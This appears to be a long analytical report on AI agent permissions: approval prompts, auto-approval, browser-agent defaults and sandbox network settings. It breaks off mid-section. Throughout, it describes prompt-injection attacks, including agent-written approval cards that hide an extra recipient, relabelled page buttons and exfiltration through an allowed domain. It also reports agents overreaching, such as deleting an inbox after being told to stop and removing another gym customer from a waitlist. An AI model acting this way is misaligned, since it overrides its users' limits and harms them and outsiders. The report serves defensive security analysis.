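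Telling an agent in the chat to ask first doesn't give users the same protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, and no other software enforced it.

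### Do people read the prompts?

In 2012, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions, though in the laboratory that was only about four people. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 42% of the laboratory group hadn't known the permissions existed.

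Claude Code users similarly approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because plans need changing more often.

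Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

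Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its own software. The testers also had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because they were just as low at the start. Part of the decline may come from differences between testers, as those who clicked through quickly probably reached 50 prompts more often. Approval fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the rest.

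Some users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains, so even an attentive user can't judge the request from the prompt.

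In Yan's study, 113 people without a professional software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on automated review by a model, and a third set standing rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that about 40% of the unrequested actions went ahead when people reviewed every action, compared with about 46% under automated review and 60% under standing rules.

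Letting 40% through is still a poor result, but much better than the 86% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. The designs of the two studies probably explain much of the difference. Yan's prompts described actions in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to keep reading. A real agent may make hundreds of harmless requests before a harmful one. Yan's study also had no attacker trying to make the harmful requests look ordinary.

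### Asking fewer questions

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, one remedy is to ask only when the answer matters. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts in the company's internal use of Claude Code by 84%. The user sets limits on which files and servers the agent can access, the agent works freely within them, and Claude Code asks when the agent tries to go further, for example by contacting a new domain.

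Anthropic didn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The limits can also have gaps, such as the one that allowed uploads to Anthropic's own address. Such limits are harder to set for a browser agent, because it can read a message and delete it on the same website.

Another option is to let users set rules in advance. In Yan's study, the rules group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

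Rules set in advance also gave the weakest protection of the three methods. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until the agent made a request. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked, and 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. This group approved unrequested actions more often than the others, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the reason. People who had already set rules may have assumed that any request that reached them had passed some kind of check.

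A narrower approach is to reuse an earlier approval only within fixed limits. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), limits the approval to particular tools and details. For example, if a user lets an agent email the hotel booking to a travelling companion, the agent could send that person an updated booking without asking, but would need a new approval to email anyone else.

### Letting software answer for the user

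Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict how each user would answer requests to share data. They asked 205 people in the United States to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with tools such as a travel booking service. The choices were to share always, share this time, refuse this time or never share. Five of the questions included data the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this might happen.

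If the right choice is to share only what the task requires, no participant chose correctly for every item. When participants mistakenly thought data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. When they recognised that it was unnecessary, they still shared it more than a third of the time.

The prediction system gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's earlier decisions, their attitudes to privacy and AI, and some personal facts such as their age group. A second program predicted the user's decisions from those of participants who had answered similarly, and passed its higher-confidence predictions to the language model.

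| Method | Agreement with the user | Share of requests decided |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.1% | 100% |
| Full system, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |
| System without the user's earlier decisions | 66.9% | 100% |
| Always share (calculated from the same data) | 69.3% | 100% |

Users had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the dataset, so a program that always approved sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time (last row). The system did slightly worse than this for a new user with no history.

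The system allowed 15.2% of the requests that users would have refused, and refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed. It was only 59.1% accurate on payment details, mostly because it refused requests that users would have allowed. A wrong refusal takes some of the user's time, but a wrong approval may release private data permanently. The system's confident predictions were more reliable, but using only those would leave about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

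The test also left out cases where users wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which may be the hardest to predict. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the user's answer, whether or not that answer was sensible. Since many participants shared data the task didn't need, an assistant that predicted their choices perfectly would share it too.

Auto mode addresses a different question. Instead of predicting what the user would click, it judges whether an action is safe and whether the user's instructions authorise it. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then examines the flagged actions. Anthropic reports these results for an earlier version:

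| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from real use at Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of Claude going too far | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |

In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy a proposed code change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise switch all checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

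The company also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm. All these figures come from Claude Code, so they are weaker support for the company's plan, announced on 22 October 2026, to extend auto mode to most Claude apps.

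Users should at least know when software answers approval requests for them. Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's developer console recorded the action as "approvalRequired: false". The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user couldn't turn off automatic review without giving up the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who has chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a prompt. Codex handled this better in their tests because its automated review was a separate setting, off by default.

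### When the agent writes the question

An approval prompt protects the user only if it describes the action correctly. If a hijacked agent writes the description, it can make a harmful action sound harmless, or leave the harmful part out. A user might see "Email the hotel booking to Anna?" and agree, without knowing that the agent will also send a copy to an attacker's address.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested a similar attack on 15 language models that acted as approvers. The user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description of it, but refused when they saw a card that listed both recipients.

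The card came from a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which works like this:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway converts the action into a standard description, Δ, with every detail, such as the recipients of an email or the amount of a payment.
3. The gateway creates the approval card from Δ. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.
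4. The user approves the card on their phone. The phone signs a digest, h = H(Δ), which is a short code calculated from the description.
5. The gateway carries out the action it has stored. If the agent tries to substitute a different action, Δ′, its digest doesn't match h and the approval doesn't apply.

European rules for online payments similarly require the payer's approval to apply to a specific amount and recipient, and changing either cancels the approval. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and could test eight of them for this kind of protection. Four of the eight allowed the action to change after approval.

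False descriptions got past a simulated approver, which compared the request with the user's task, 54% of the time when the agent wrote the approval card and 3% when the gateway wrote it. The 15 language models tested caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a tired user would notice an extra recipient.

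In these experiments, the separate phone added no measurable protection beyond a card that trusted software displayed on the user's own computer. Kodathala and colleagues also had the agent send many requests to a simulated person who could tire of them. Even with accurate cards, harmful requests got through 45% to 60% of the time.

Auto mode avoids false descriptions in another way. Its main check receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages it has read. A hijacked agent therefore can't get a dangerous command approved by describing it as safe.

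Accurate cards are harder to produce for browser agents. An email tool has a field for each recipient, which the gateway can copy onto the card. If the agent only asks to click a button, trusted software may have no information about the button except its label, which the page supplies. When LayerX renamed Google Drive's "Share" button "Request feedback", an accurate report of the click would have repeated the false name. It would be safer for the agent to share files through a connector, where the file and the recipient are explicit.

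### The bridge installed by Claude Desktop

In April 2026, Alexander Hanff, who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, found an Anthropic file in the Brave browser's folder on his Mac while debugging his own program. He had installed Claude Desktop but never a Claude browser extension. On a second Mac he found seven identical copies, for Chrome, Brave, Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera, though only Chrome and Brave were installed there.

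The file is a native messaging manifest, which lets certain browser extensions start a particular program on the computer. This one allowed three extensions to start a helper program inside Claude Desktop. The helper runs outside the browser's sandbox, with the same access to the computer as the user.

Hanff acknowledges that the file does nothing by itself. The helper starts only when one of the three extensions calls it, and he had none of them installed. If one is installed, the bridge connects Claude's software on the computer to the browser. Claude can then read pages, fill in forms and use accounts the user is already logged in to.

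The file alone does make one kind of attack easier, because an attacker who took over one of the three extensions could start the helper immediately, without first registering a manifest. Hanff overstates the risk when he says that prompt injection could compromise the feature about one time in four. That figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of the browser extension without safeguards, and those tests don't apply to someone who has only the file.

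Hanff called the bridge spyware. In *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (22 April 2026), the security company Malwarebytes considered the word unfair, since the bridge is a standard browser mechanism that does nothing without an extension. But it agreed that Anthropic had given attackers more to exploit and should have told users. Other people had confirmed the finding online, mostly on Macs, while the behaviour on Windows and Linux was unclear. Malwarebytes found no public rebuttal from Anthropic, and its article includes no reply to its request for a response.

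The lack of consent matters more than the word "spyware". Users weren't told about the bridge and had no chance to refuse it. Removing it was also difficult, because Claude Desktop recreated the files after a user deleted them. Hanff counted 31 installations in the program's logs, and he argues that the installations broke EU privacy law. A user who later installs the Claude extension in Chrome agrees to that extension, but this doesn't justify Anthropic having already prepared Brave and Opera.

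Hanff's proposal seems reasonable. Anthropic could register the bridge only when the user installs the extension, and only in that browser. Claude Desktop could list its browser connections in the settings, with a switch to remove each one. People who want browser control would lose almost nothing, because they already choose to install the extension.

In November 2026, a user claimed that Dots, an OpenAI agent, had opened their browser unprompted. This claim is much harder to assess because it comes from one person, and it is unclear whether a setting or an earlier approval had allowed the action. A log of each permission and its use would help settle such cases.

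### What an "Elevated Risk" label adds

OpenAI warns users more openly by putting "Elevated Risk" labels on some of its network features. The most common risk with these features is prompt injection. *Elevated Risk labels* gives the example of network access in Codex, where the settings screen shows the label and explains what the feature changes, what risks it may bring and when it is appropriate to use.

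The labelled features are optional, so users can refuse them and keep the rest of the service. But a user who sees the label while changing a setting doesn't yet know which sites the agent will visit or which data it will handle there. The label also has no levels and gives no attack success rate, so users can't tell from it which of two labelled features is safer.

OpenAI offers these features outside its standard warranties and says people should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risks. This puts part of the responsibility on the user, who usually knows much less about those risks than OpenAI does. The company may remove a label once it decides that the risks are "reasonably mitigated", but it doesn't define a threshold, so users can't tell from the removal how much safer the feature has become.

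## What do the products allow by default?

A default is the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. If someone subscribes to an assistant and asks it that day to find a hotel in Lisbon, the defaults determine whether it opens a browser, which accounts it can use there and how often it stops to ask. Makers change these settings often, so the tables below include dates for them where possible.

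### Browser control in ChatGPT and Claude

"Not stated" means that the maker's help page for the feature doesn't answer the question.

| | ChatGPT, cloud browser | ChatGPT, built-in browser | ChatGPT, Chrome extension | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date documented | November 2026 | July and August 2026 | June and August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Before the user acts | Ready in ChatGPT Work on paid plans | Off until the user installs the Browser plugin | Off until the user installs it | Off until the user installs it |
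| Signed-in sessions | Those made there | Those made there | Those in the user's Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome |
| Sites the maker blocks | Some, for safety or compliance (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | High-risk sites, such as adult sites |
| What needs approval | Each new site, and consequential actions | Each new site | Each new site, and any use of browsing history | Sensitive steps, and whatever an automatic check refers to the user |
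| Can the user turn approval off? | For sites | For sites | For sites, but not for history | Yes, perhaps with a few exceptions |
| Browsing memories | Not stated | Not stated | Follow the user's general memory setting | Not stated |
| Business plans | The workspace may restrict access | The workspace may restrict features | Not stated | Administrators can restrict sites |
| Source | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

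The extensions have no access unless the user installs them. ChatGPT's cloud browser needs no setup, and OpenAI has ChatGPT decide when to use it, so a new subscriber may first learn of it from a request to open a hotel's site. The bridge that Claude Desktop placed in several browsers' folders was also set up in advance, for an extension the user might never install.

Claude Desktop is stricter about the extension itself. According to Anthropic, users who have installed the extension and connected it to the desktop app must still switch it on for each conversation. A malicious file in a conversation about a spreadsheet therefore can't use the extension to reach the user's mailbox unless the user has switched it on in that conversation.

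All three ChatGPT browsers ask before visiting a new site, but what that approval exposes depends on the browser. If the user lets the agent open Gmail through the Chrome extension, it sees their inbox, while in the cloud browser it sees a login page, at least the first time. According to OpenAI, the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites when it launched in July 2026. By November it could, and it kept each login for later tasks.

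The built-in browser starts without the user's Chrome logins, but OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the extension could use an existing login. Users may therefore leave the safer default the first time a website asks for a password. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Chrome extension can now read your tabs* reports that the extension now also lets ChatGPT read open tabs and respond to text the user highlights, abilities added since its launch.

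Anthropic is more open about the sites and actions it restricts. *Using Claude in Chrome safely* names categories of site that Claude cannot access, and the permissions guide bars it from buying things, creating accounts, permanently deleting emails and trading shares. The guide also bars Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content", which would rule out prompt injection if it worked reliably. Zenity's attacks on Claude succeeded because the model followed such instructions, so this item is better read as an aim than as a limit.

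### Automatic approval becomes the default

When LayerX published ClaudeBleed in May 2026, Claude's extension by default asked users before acting. By 30 August, Anthropic had made "Automatically approve", the extension's version of auto mode, the default in the newer side panel. This panel runs as a Cowork session. Max and Team subscribers already had it, and Pro subscribers were to get it within weeks. Enterprise customers keep the older panel until their administrator enables Cowork in the cloud.

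Anthropic made the same change in Claude Code for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. On 22 October it said most other Claude apps on those plans would follow a week later. Enterprise administrators get an email before the change reaches their organisation. In Claude Code, people who had chosen a different default could get a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.

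In its permissions guide, however, Anthropic advises people to watch closely or consider going back to manual approval when a task involves money, messages sent in the user's name or important files. Emailing the hotel booking to a travelling companion is such a task, so a cautious user would have to change the default before letting an agent do it.

OpenAI offers a similar choice for websites in the cloud browser but keeps the strictest option as the default. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve addresses that look safe, or allow every website, which OpenAI does not recommend. With either setting, users must still separately confirm a booking or payment. Claude's automatic mode, by contrast, checks individual actions as well as sites.

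Both companies let users allow more than the defaults do. Claude's "Skip all approvals" mode removes the prompts and the automatic check. Anthropic's guide says that nothing pauses Claude in this mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. These statements can't both be literally true, and a user can't tell from the guide which one applies.

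TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a full-access setting in the ChatGPT desktop app that comes with a warning of a significantly higher risk of "data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour". Another setting lets ChatGPT control any app on the computer. TechFinitive saw ChatGPT operate Spotify, Adobe InDesign and the Mac App Store with this setting on.

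A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much removing the checks weakens security. The firm ran each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times, using Claude Code and Codex as they stood on 17 July 2026.

| Agent | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% of attacks succeeded | 19.03% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's newer models | 0% | 0.09% on average |

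The setting made much more difference in Codex than in Claude in this test. The firm used its own browser connection, so the test did not cover the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension. OpenAI has since updated its automatic review, and Michael and Roesner found that this review was off by default in Codex in mid-2026, so neither Codex figure necessarily applies to a new user.

### Gemini, Copilot, Comet and Leo

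The evidence on the other four browsers is less complete, and some of it comes from outside researchers instead of the makers.

| Product | Logins the agent can use | Known limits and approvals | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome | Asks before certain sensitive sites and before using a saved password, and is meant to ask before purchases and messages | December 2025 design |
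| Copilot in Edge | Those in Edge's cookies | No access to saved passwords, autofill data or the wallet | Late 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Those in Comet | Asks more often than it did in 2025, but users have to list any forbidden sites themselves | March 2026 |
| Brave Leo | None for typing or clicking in the tested version; a separate test agent had its own profile | Asked before reading another tab | December 2025 to February 2026 |

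This evidence doesn't show, for any of the four, whether the user can turn approvals off, whether browsing memories are on, what network access any code sandbox has or how business plans differ. Gemini, Copilot and the two Chrome extensions start with the user's existing logins, but Brave's test agent does not.

### Claude's network setting, plan by plan

In late 2025, Claude's code sandbox reportedly had network access by default on Pro and Max accounts but not on Team and Enterprise accounts. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic still listed network access as on by default for Free, Pro, Max and Ultra, and off for new Enterprise organisations.

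For Team plans, the plan summary on Anthropic's help page describes network access as disabled until an owner enables it, but the setup instructions on the same page describe it as on by default and limited to package managers. Anthropic had published both statements by 22 May, so the contradiction lasted at least six months. The owner of a Team account has to check the organisation's settings to find out which is true.

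In a smaller inconsistency, the same page lists code execution as on by default for individuals, but its instructions for them include turning it on in the settings.

On an individual plan with network access turned on, the assistant can reach 16 listed domains. They belong to Anthropic, GitHub and the public registries from which programmers install software packages. The list includes api.anthropic.com, which Rehberger used to take data out of the sandbox in 2025, but its inclusion doesn't show that his attack still works.

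Organisations can choose between four levels:

1. No network access.
2. Package managers only.
3. Package managers and any domains the owner adds.
4. All domains, apart from those on Anthropic's legal blocklist.

Anthropic gives no reason for treating the plans differently. According to Anthropic, network access lets Claude install software and fetch current data, but turning it off stops code in the sandbox from sending private data out, even if a prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start at the first level and move up as they gain confidence, while individual accounts start at the second level.

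One plausible explanation is that companies have administrators who can allow more access when a task fails. An individual might see only that Claude couldn't finish a spreadsheet and not know which setting to change. Companies also handle their customers' data and may have promised to control where it goes. Neither reason would mean that an individual's data is at less risk.

Anthropic notes that MCP connections keep working when network access is switched off. Its claim on the same page that switching off network access eliminates the risk of data leaving the sandbox "entirely" is therefore too strong for a user who has connected other services.

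### Tighter limits for programmers

OpenAI's network defaults differ by product. In *Agent internet access*, OpenAI says that Codex's cloud version has full internet access while it runs a project's setup scripts. OpenAI then turns access off before the agent starts work because of "elevated security and safety risks". OpenAI says the Codex desktop app also keeps the network off unless the user changes its configuration.

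Ordinary ChatGPT was nearly as strict at the start of the year. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that code run in ChatGPT could not contact outside servers, though it could install packages through OpenAI's own proxies. By August, it seemed that code could no longer install packages this way.

In ChatGPT Work, by contrast, code could contact outside services and the default appeared to allow every domain, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a summary of tests he ran in August. Willison (2026) called the product "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful". The summary is second-hand evidence from one person's tests, so it is weaker than a statement in OpenAI's documentation would be.

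| Product | Network access for code by default | Documented or tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, individual plans | 16 approved domains | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude, Team | Off or package managers only, depending on the passage | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude, new Enterprise organisations | Off | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Off, apparently including package installation | August 2026 | The AI Wire |
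| ChatGPT Work, cloud version | Apparently every domain | August 2026 | The AI Wire |
| Codex, cloud version | Off once setup is complete | No date | OpenAI |
| Codex, desktop app | Off | No date | OpenAI |

If Willison is right about Work, OpenAI by default gives office workers access that it withholds from programmers for safety reasons. Programmers are also more likely to know how to write an allowlist. Anthropic reasoned the opposite way when it gave Cowork stronger isolation than Claude Code.

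In Claude Code's manual mode, most tools that make network requests need the user's approval by default, according to Anthropic. But manual mode has not been the default on individual and Team plans since August, so new users on those plans get this protection only if they choose that mode.

### Personal and business accounts

As with network access, Anthropic gives businesses the more cautious default for memory. Claude's memory, which carries information from one conversation to later ones, is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts and off for Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 25 August 2026. It covers both chat and Cowork's cloud sessions, and excludes topics such as health unless the user chooses to include them. The notes don't mention whether Claude remembers pages it has read in a browser.

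OpenAI's closest equivalent to a browsing memory is Computer History, which records activity in the apps and websites a user selects on a Mac. It is off by default for everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI also required administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts to grant access before employees could turn it on. Anthropic similarly requires administrators to approve the tools that let Claude send email through Microsoft 365.

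Anthropic doesn't always give Team accounts the same defaults as Enterprise accounts. Memory is off by default for both, but Team accounts moved to automatic approval at the same time as Pro and Max accounts. A small company on the Team plan can't assume it has Enterprise defaults just because Anthropic sells the plan as a business product.

Personal accounts are occasionally more restricted than business ones. For individual plans, Anthropic disables public sharing of conversations that contain files Claude has made, but it doesn't list the same restriction for businesses. An organisation can also loosen its settings to give every employee's sandbox access to all domains.

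The more lasting advantage of a business account is that an administrator can set limits the user can't remove. If an administrator blocks a site for Claude in Chrome, an employee can't override the block by approving the site. Individuals have to find the protective settings themselves. Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outside connections, is off by default on personal accounts too, and users can turn it on under Settings > Security.

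## What should the default permissions be?

Lockdown Mode is off by default. Users can turn it on in a few seconds, but the default still matters because people often keep the setting they start with, including people who would have chosen differently if asked.

### Why defaults matter when users can change them

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results with a total of 73,675 participants. Each compared an opt-out version of a choice, where people got an option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. For yes-or-no choices, people ended up with the option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. Across all the results, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

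For an assistant with a million subscribers, a 27-point difference would mean about 270,000 people had approval prompts on or off only because of the maker's choice. This is only an illustration, because the effect varied widely. The default clearly increased uptake in 46 of the 58 sets, had no clear effect in ten and reduced it in two. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

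People may keep a default because they take it as advice, because changing it takes effort, or because it feels like something they already have. Two raters judged how much each study's design involved each reason. Defaults worked better where they looked like advice or like something people already had. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies made it hard to opt out, as some real systems do. Chile, for instance, once required a notarised statement from anyone who didn't want to be an organ donor.

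Jachimowicz and colleagues sorted the choices they studied into consumer, environmental and health decisions, with no category for security. The idea that people treat a default as advice probably applies well to security too. A new subscriber knows far less about prompt injection than the assistant's maker does, and can reasonably take the maker's setting as a recommendation.

Security defaults also work differently from pension defaults. In one well-known study, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default and 50% when it wasn't. Once enrolled, an employee has little reason to think about the plan again. A strict browser default, however, interrupts the user every time the agent reaches a login page, and the assistant may offer to relax it on the spot. Users are therefore probably less likely to keep strict security defaults than the pension figures suggest,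 and may be more likely to keep permissive ones, which don't interrupt them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions run without permission checks, which fits this pattern because users have to switch the checks off.

A scan of exposed agents provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of the agent OpenClaw exposed on the internet, many with their default configuration. We can't tell from the scan how many other owners avoided exposure by changing their settings.

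People notice that a default is too strict when a task fails, and can then change it, but they may not discover that one is too loose until after a theft, if ever. This favours starting strict, as long as the assistant then offers a small exception, such as access to one hotel account, instead of offering to turn off all approvals.

A maker could also preselect nothing and ask every new user to choose. *The Limits of Defaults* describes a study of donation in which 82% agreed when donating was the default and 42% when they had to opt in. With no default, 79% agreed, so the opt-in version apparently kept many willing people from agreeing. Asking new users about browser access would show what they want the assistant to do, but most of them couldn't judge how risky that access is.

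### Keeping agents out of signed-in accounts

David Kohlbrenner, who ran the University of Washington's browser tests with Franziska Roesner, thinks browser agents "aren't ready for the public", though he says they may be eventually. He told the university that even fairly savvy users shouldn't trust an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank logins.

In December 2025, the analyst firm Gartner similarly advised companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). Gartner warned in its report that default settings in these browsers "prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

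The main argument for keeping the agent logged out, as for giving it a separate browser profile, is that an agent fooled by an attacker still can't read a mailbox it isn't signed in to. Keeping it logged out also spares the user disputes over who did what. Nunzio Fiore, head of the Italian agent company Memori, points out in Cybersecurity360 that when an agent works in someone's own session, the website's records show only that person. A user who denies making a purchase may have no way to prove that the agent made it.

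Restrictive defaults make an assistant less useful. Firefox's AI mode, the least risky product in the Washington tests, was also the least capable. A logged-out agent can compare hotels, but it can't see members' rates or book through the user's account.

Javvad Malik, of the security training company KnowBe4, objected to Gartner's advice, saying that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies". Fiore cites a finding by the internet company Akamai that almost half of corporate AI use bypasses security controls, largely through browser extensions. Both men work for companies that sell an alternative to a ban, but people do find ways around bans. A logged-out default is easier to accept than a ban, because a person who wants the agent to make a booking can sign it in to one site without looking for another product.

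Gartner was also advising companies, which hold other people's data and have administrators to enforce a block. Some of the risks it cited, such as agents booking the wrong flights through bad reasoning, don't require an attacker. Advice that applies "for now" should also come with a clear condition for ending it. Kohlbrenner names no success rate or safeguard that would change his mind, and Gartner's condition, that companies can manage the risks adequately, is just as vague.

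### Safeguards for everyone, strict modes for some

OpenAI and Google let agents into signed-in accounts and try to make that reasonably safe. OpenAI keeps Lockdown Mode optional and argues that people should be able to decide whether to use features with known risks. Parker says Chrome's defences aim to make attacks difficult and costly, and that Google will adjust them to reduce unnecessary friction. In August 2026, Google's Mark Berschadski made a commercial case to companies that the browser is the natural place to keep an agent under control because it already holds an employee's work and identity.

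Built-in safeguards protect people who never open the settings, and Chrome's automatic updates deliver fixes to them quickly. The safeguards also seem to help. SC Media reported that Gemini in Chrome did best of the five products Zenity attacked for its August 2026 talk. The researchers couldn't get it to interfere with local files, and it opened a malicious address only when they split the address into pieces for it to reassemble. But they did get it to delete a user's rented servers.

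A moderate default may also protect more people than a strict one that many of them switch off. The evidence from Claude Code partly supports this, though programmers can find and change such settings more easily than most people.

The approach is weakest for people who don't know they are at high risk. A journalist's source or someone with an abusive former partner may have as much reason as an executive to use Lockdown Mode, but no security team to recommend it. The research on defaults suggests that many of these people will leave it off.

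OpenAI's appeal to choice also assumes that the person who picks the setting bears the loss. But a hijacked agent may send phishing messages to the user's contacts, who had no say in the setting. An agent can also harm outsiders without being hijacked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that got around an Australian gym's booking limits and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved that, and the agent couldn't undo it.

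Competition may also lead makers to set looser defaults than they would like. Roesner attributes the rush to release agentic browsers to competitive pressure, and a company that adds a login step to every booking risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

The right default permissions depend heavily on how firm the built-in limits are. Cybersecurity360 judges that Chrome half meets the NCSC's call for fixed rules, because its list of permitted sites is a fixed rule while the critic is a model. That may be generous, because although ordinary software enforces the list, a model helps write it. Parker writes that when the agent tries to open a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant.

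### Narrow powers for each task

The third approach applies least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle is that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. The NCSC adds a time limit, advising that agents get the minimum access "for the shortest time required", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. To book three nights in Lisbon at up to 150 euros a night, an agent might get access to one hotel account for half an hour, with a spending limit of 450 euros.

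OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends this approach to companies and explains why limits on sites and spending aren't enough. In its example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The supplier and price may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to renew the subscription, and doing so would commit the company to a new contract. The agent's authority therefore has to specify the task as well.

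OpenAI suggests that a company's systems create a digital pass, or token, for each task to record who asked for what. The agent would exchange this token for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular service and action. It would need new permission for a sensitive step outside the task.

The guide also offers a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing an agent can finish before someone or something else has to make another independent decision. If the user must approve every booking, the agent can't complete a wrong booking on its own, but it may still be able to leak an address.

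Applying this to consumer browsers is hard because most websites offer only one kind of login. A hotel's cookie doesn't distinguish between an agent that may book a room and one that may change the password. The browser can restrict the agent to the hotel's site, but finer limits require either software that can identify what each button does or a separate connection that the hotel provides for agents.

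Someone also has to write the grant, and the people who set rules in advance in Yan's study put off most of their decisions. The assistant could draft the grant from the user's request before reading any web page, so that an attacker's text couldn't affect the draft. The user could then approve it on one screen. If the assistant later found a fourth hotel outside the grant, it would have to ask again. Too many of these questions would tempt people to allow everything, so users might still switch protections off even with narrow grants.

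Narrow permissions limit the harm one careless approval can do, including to other people. They don't remove the danger, since the gym agent did its damage in the booking system it needed for its task.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise recommends least privilege and sandboxes to organisations that deploy agents. Individuals probably need these limits at least as much, because they have no security staff.

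### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, gives developers a simple way to decide when an agent needs supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

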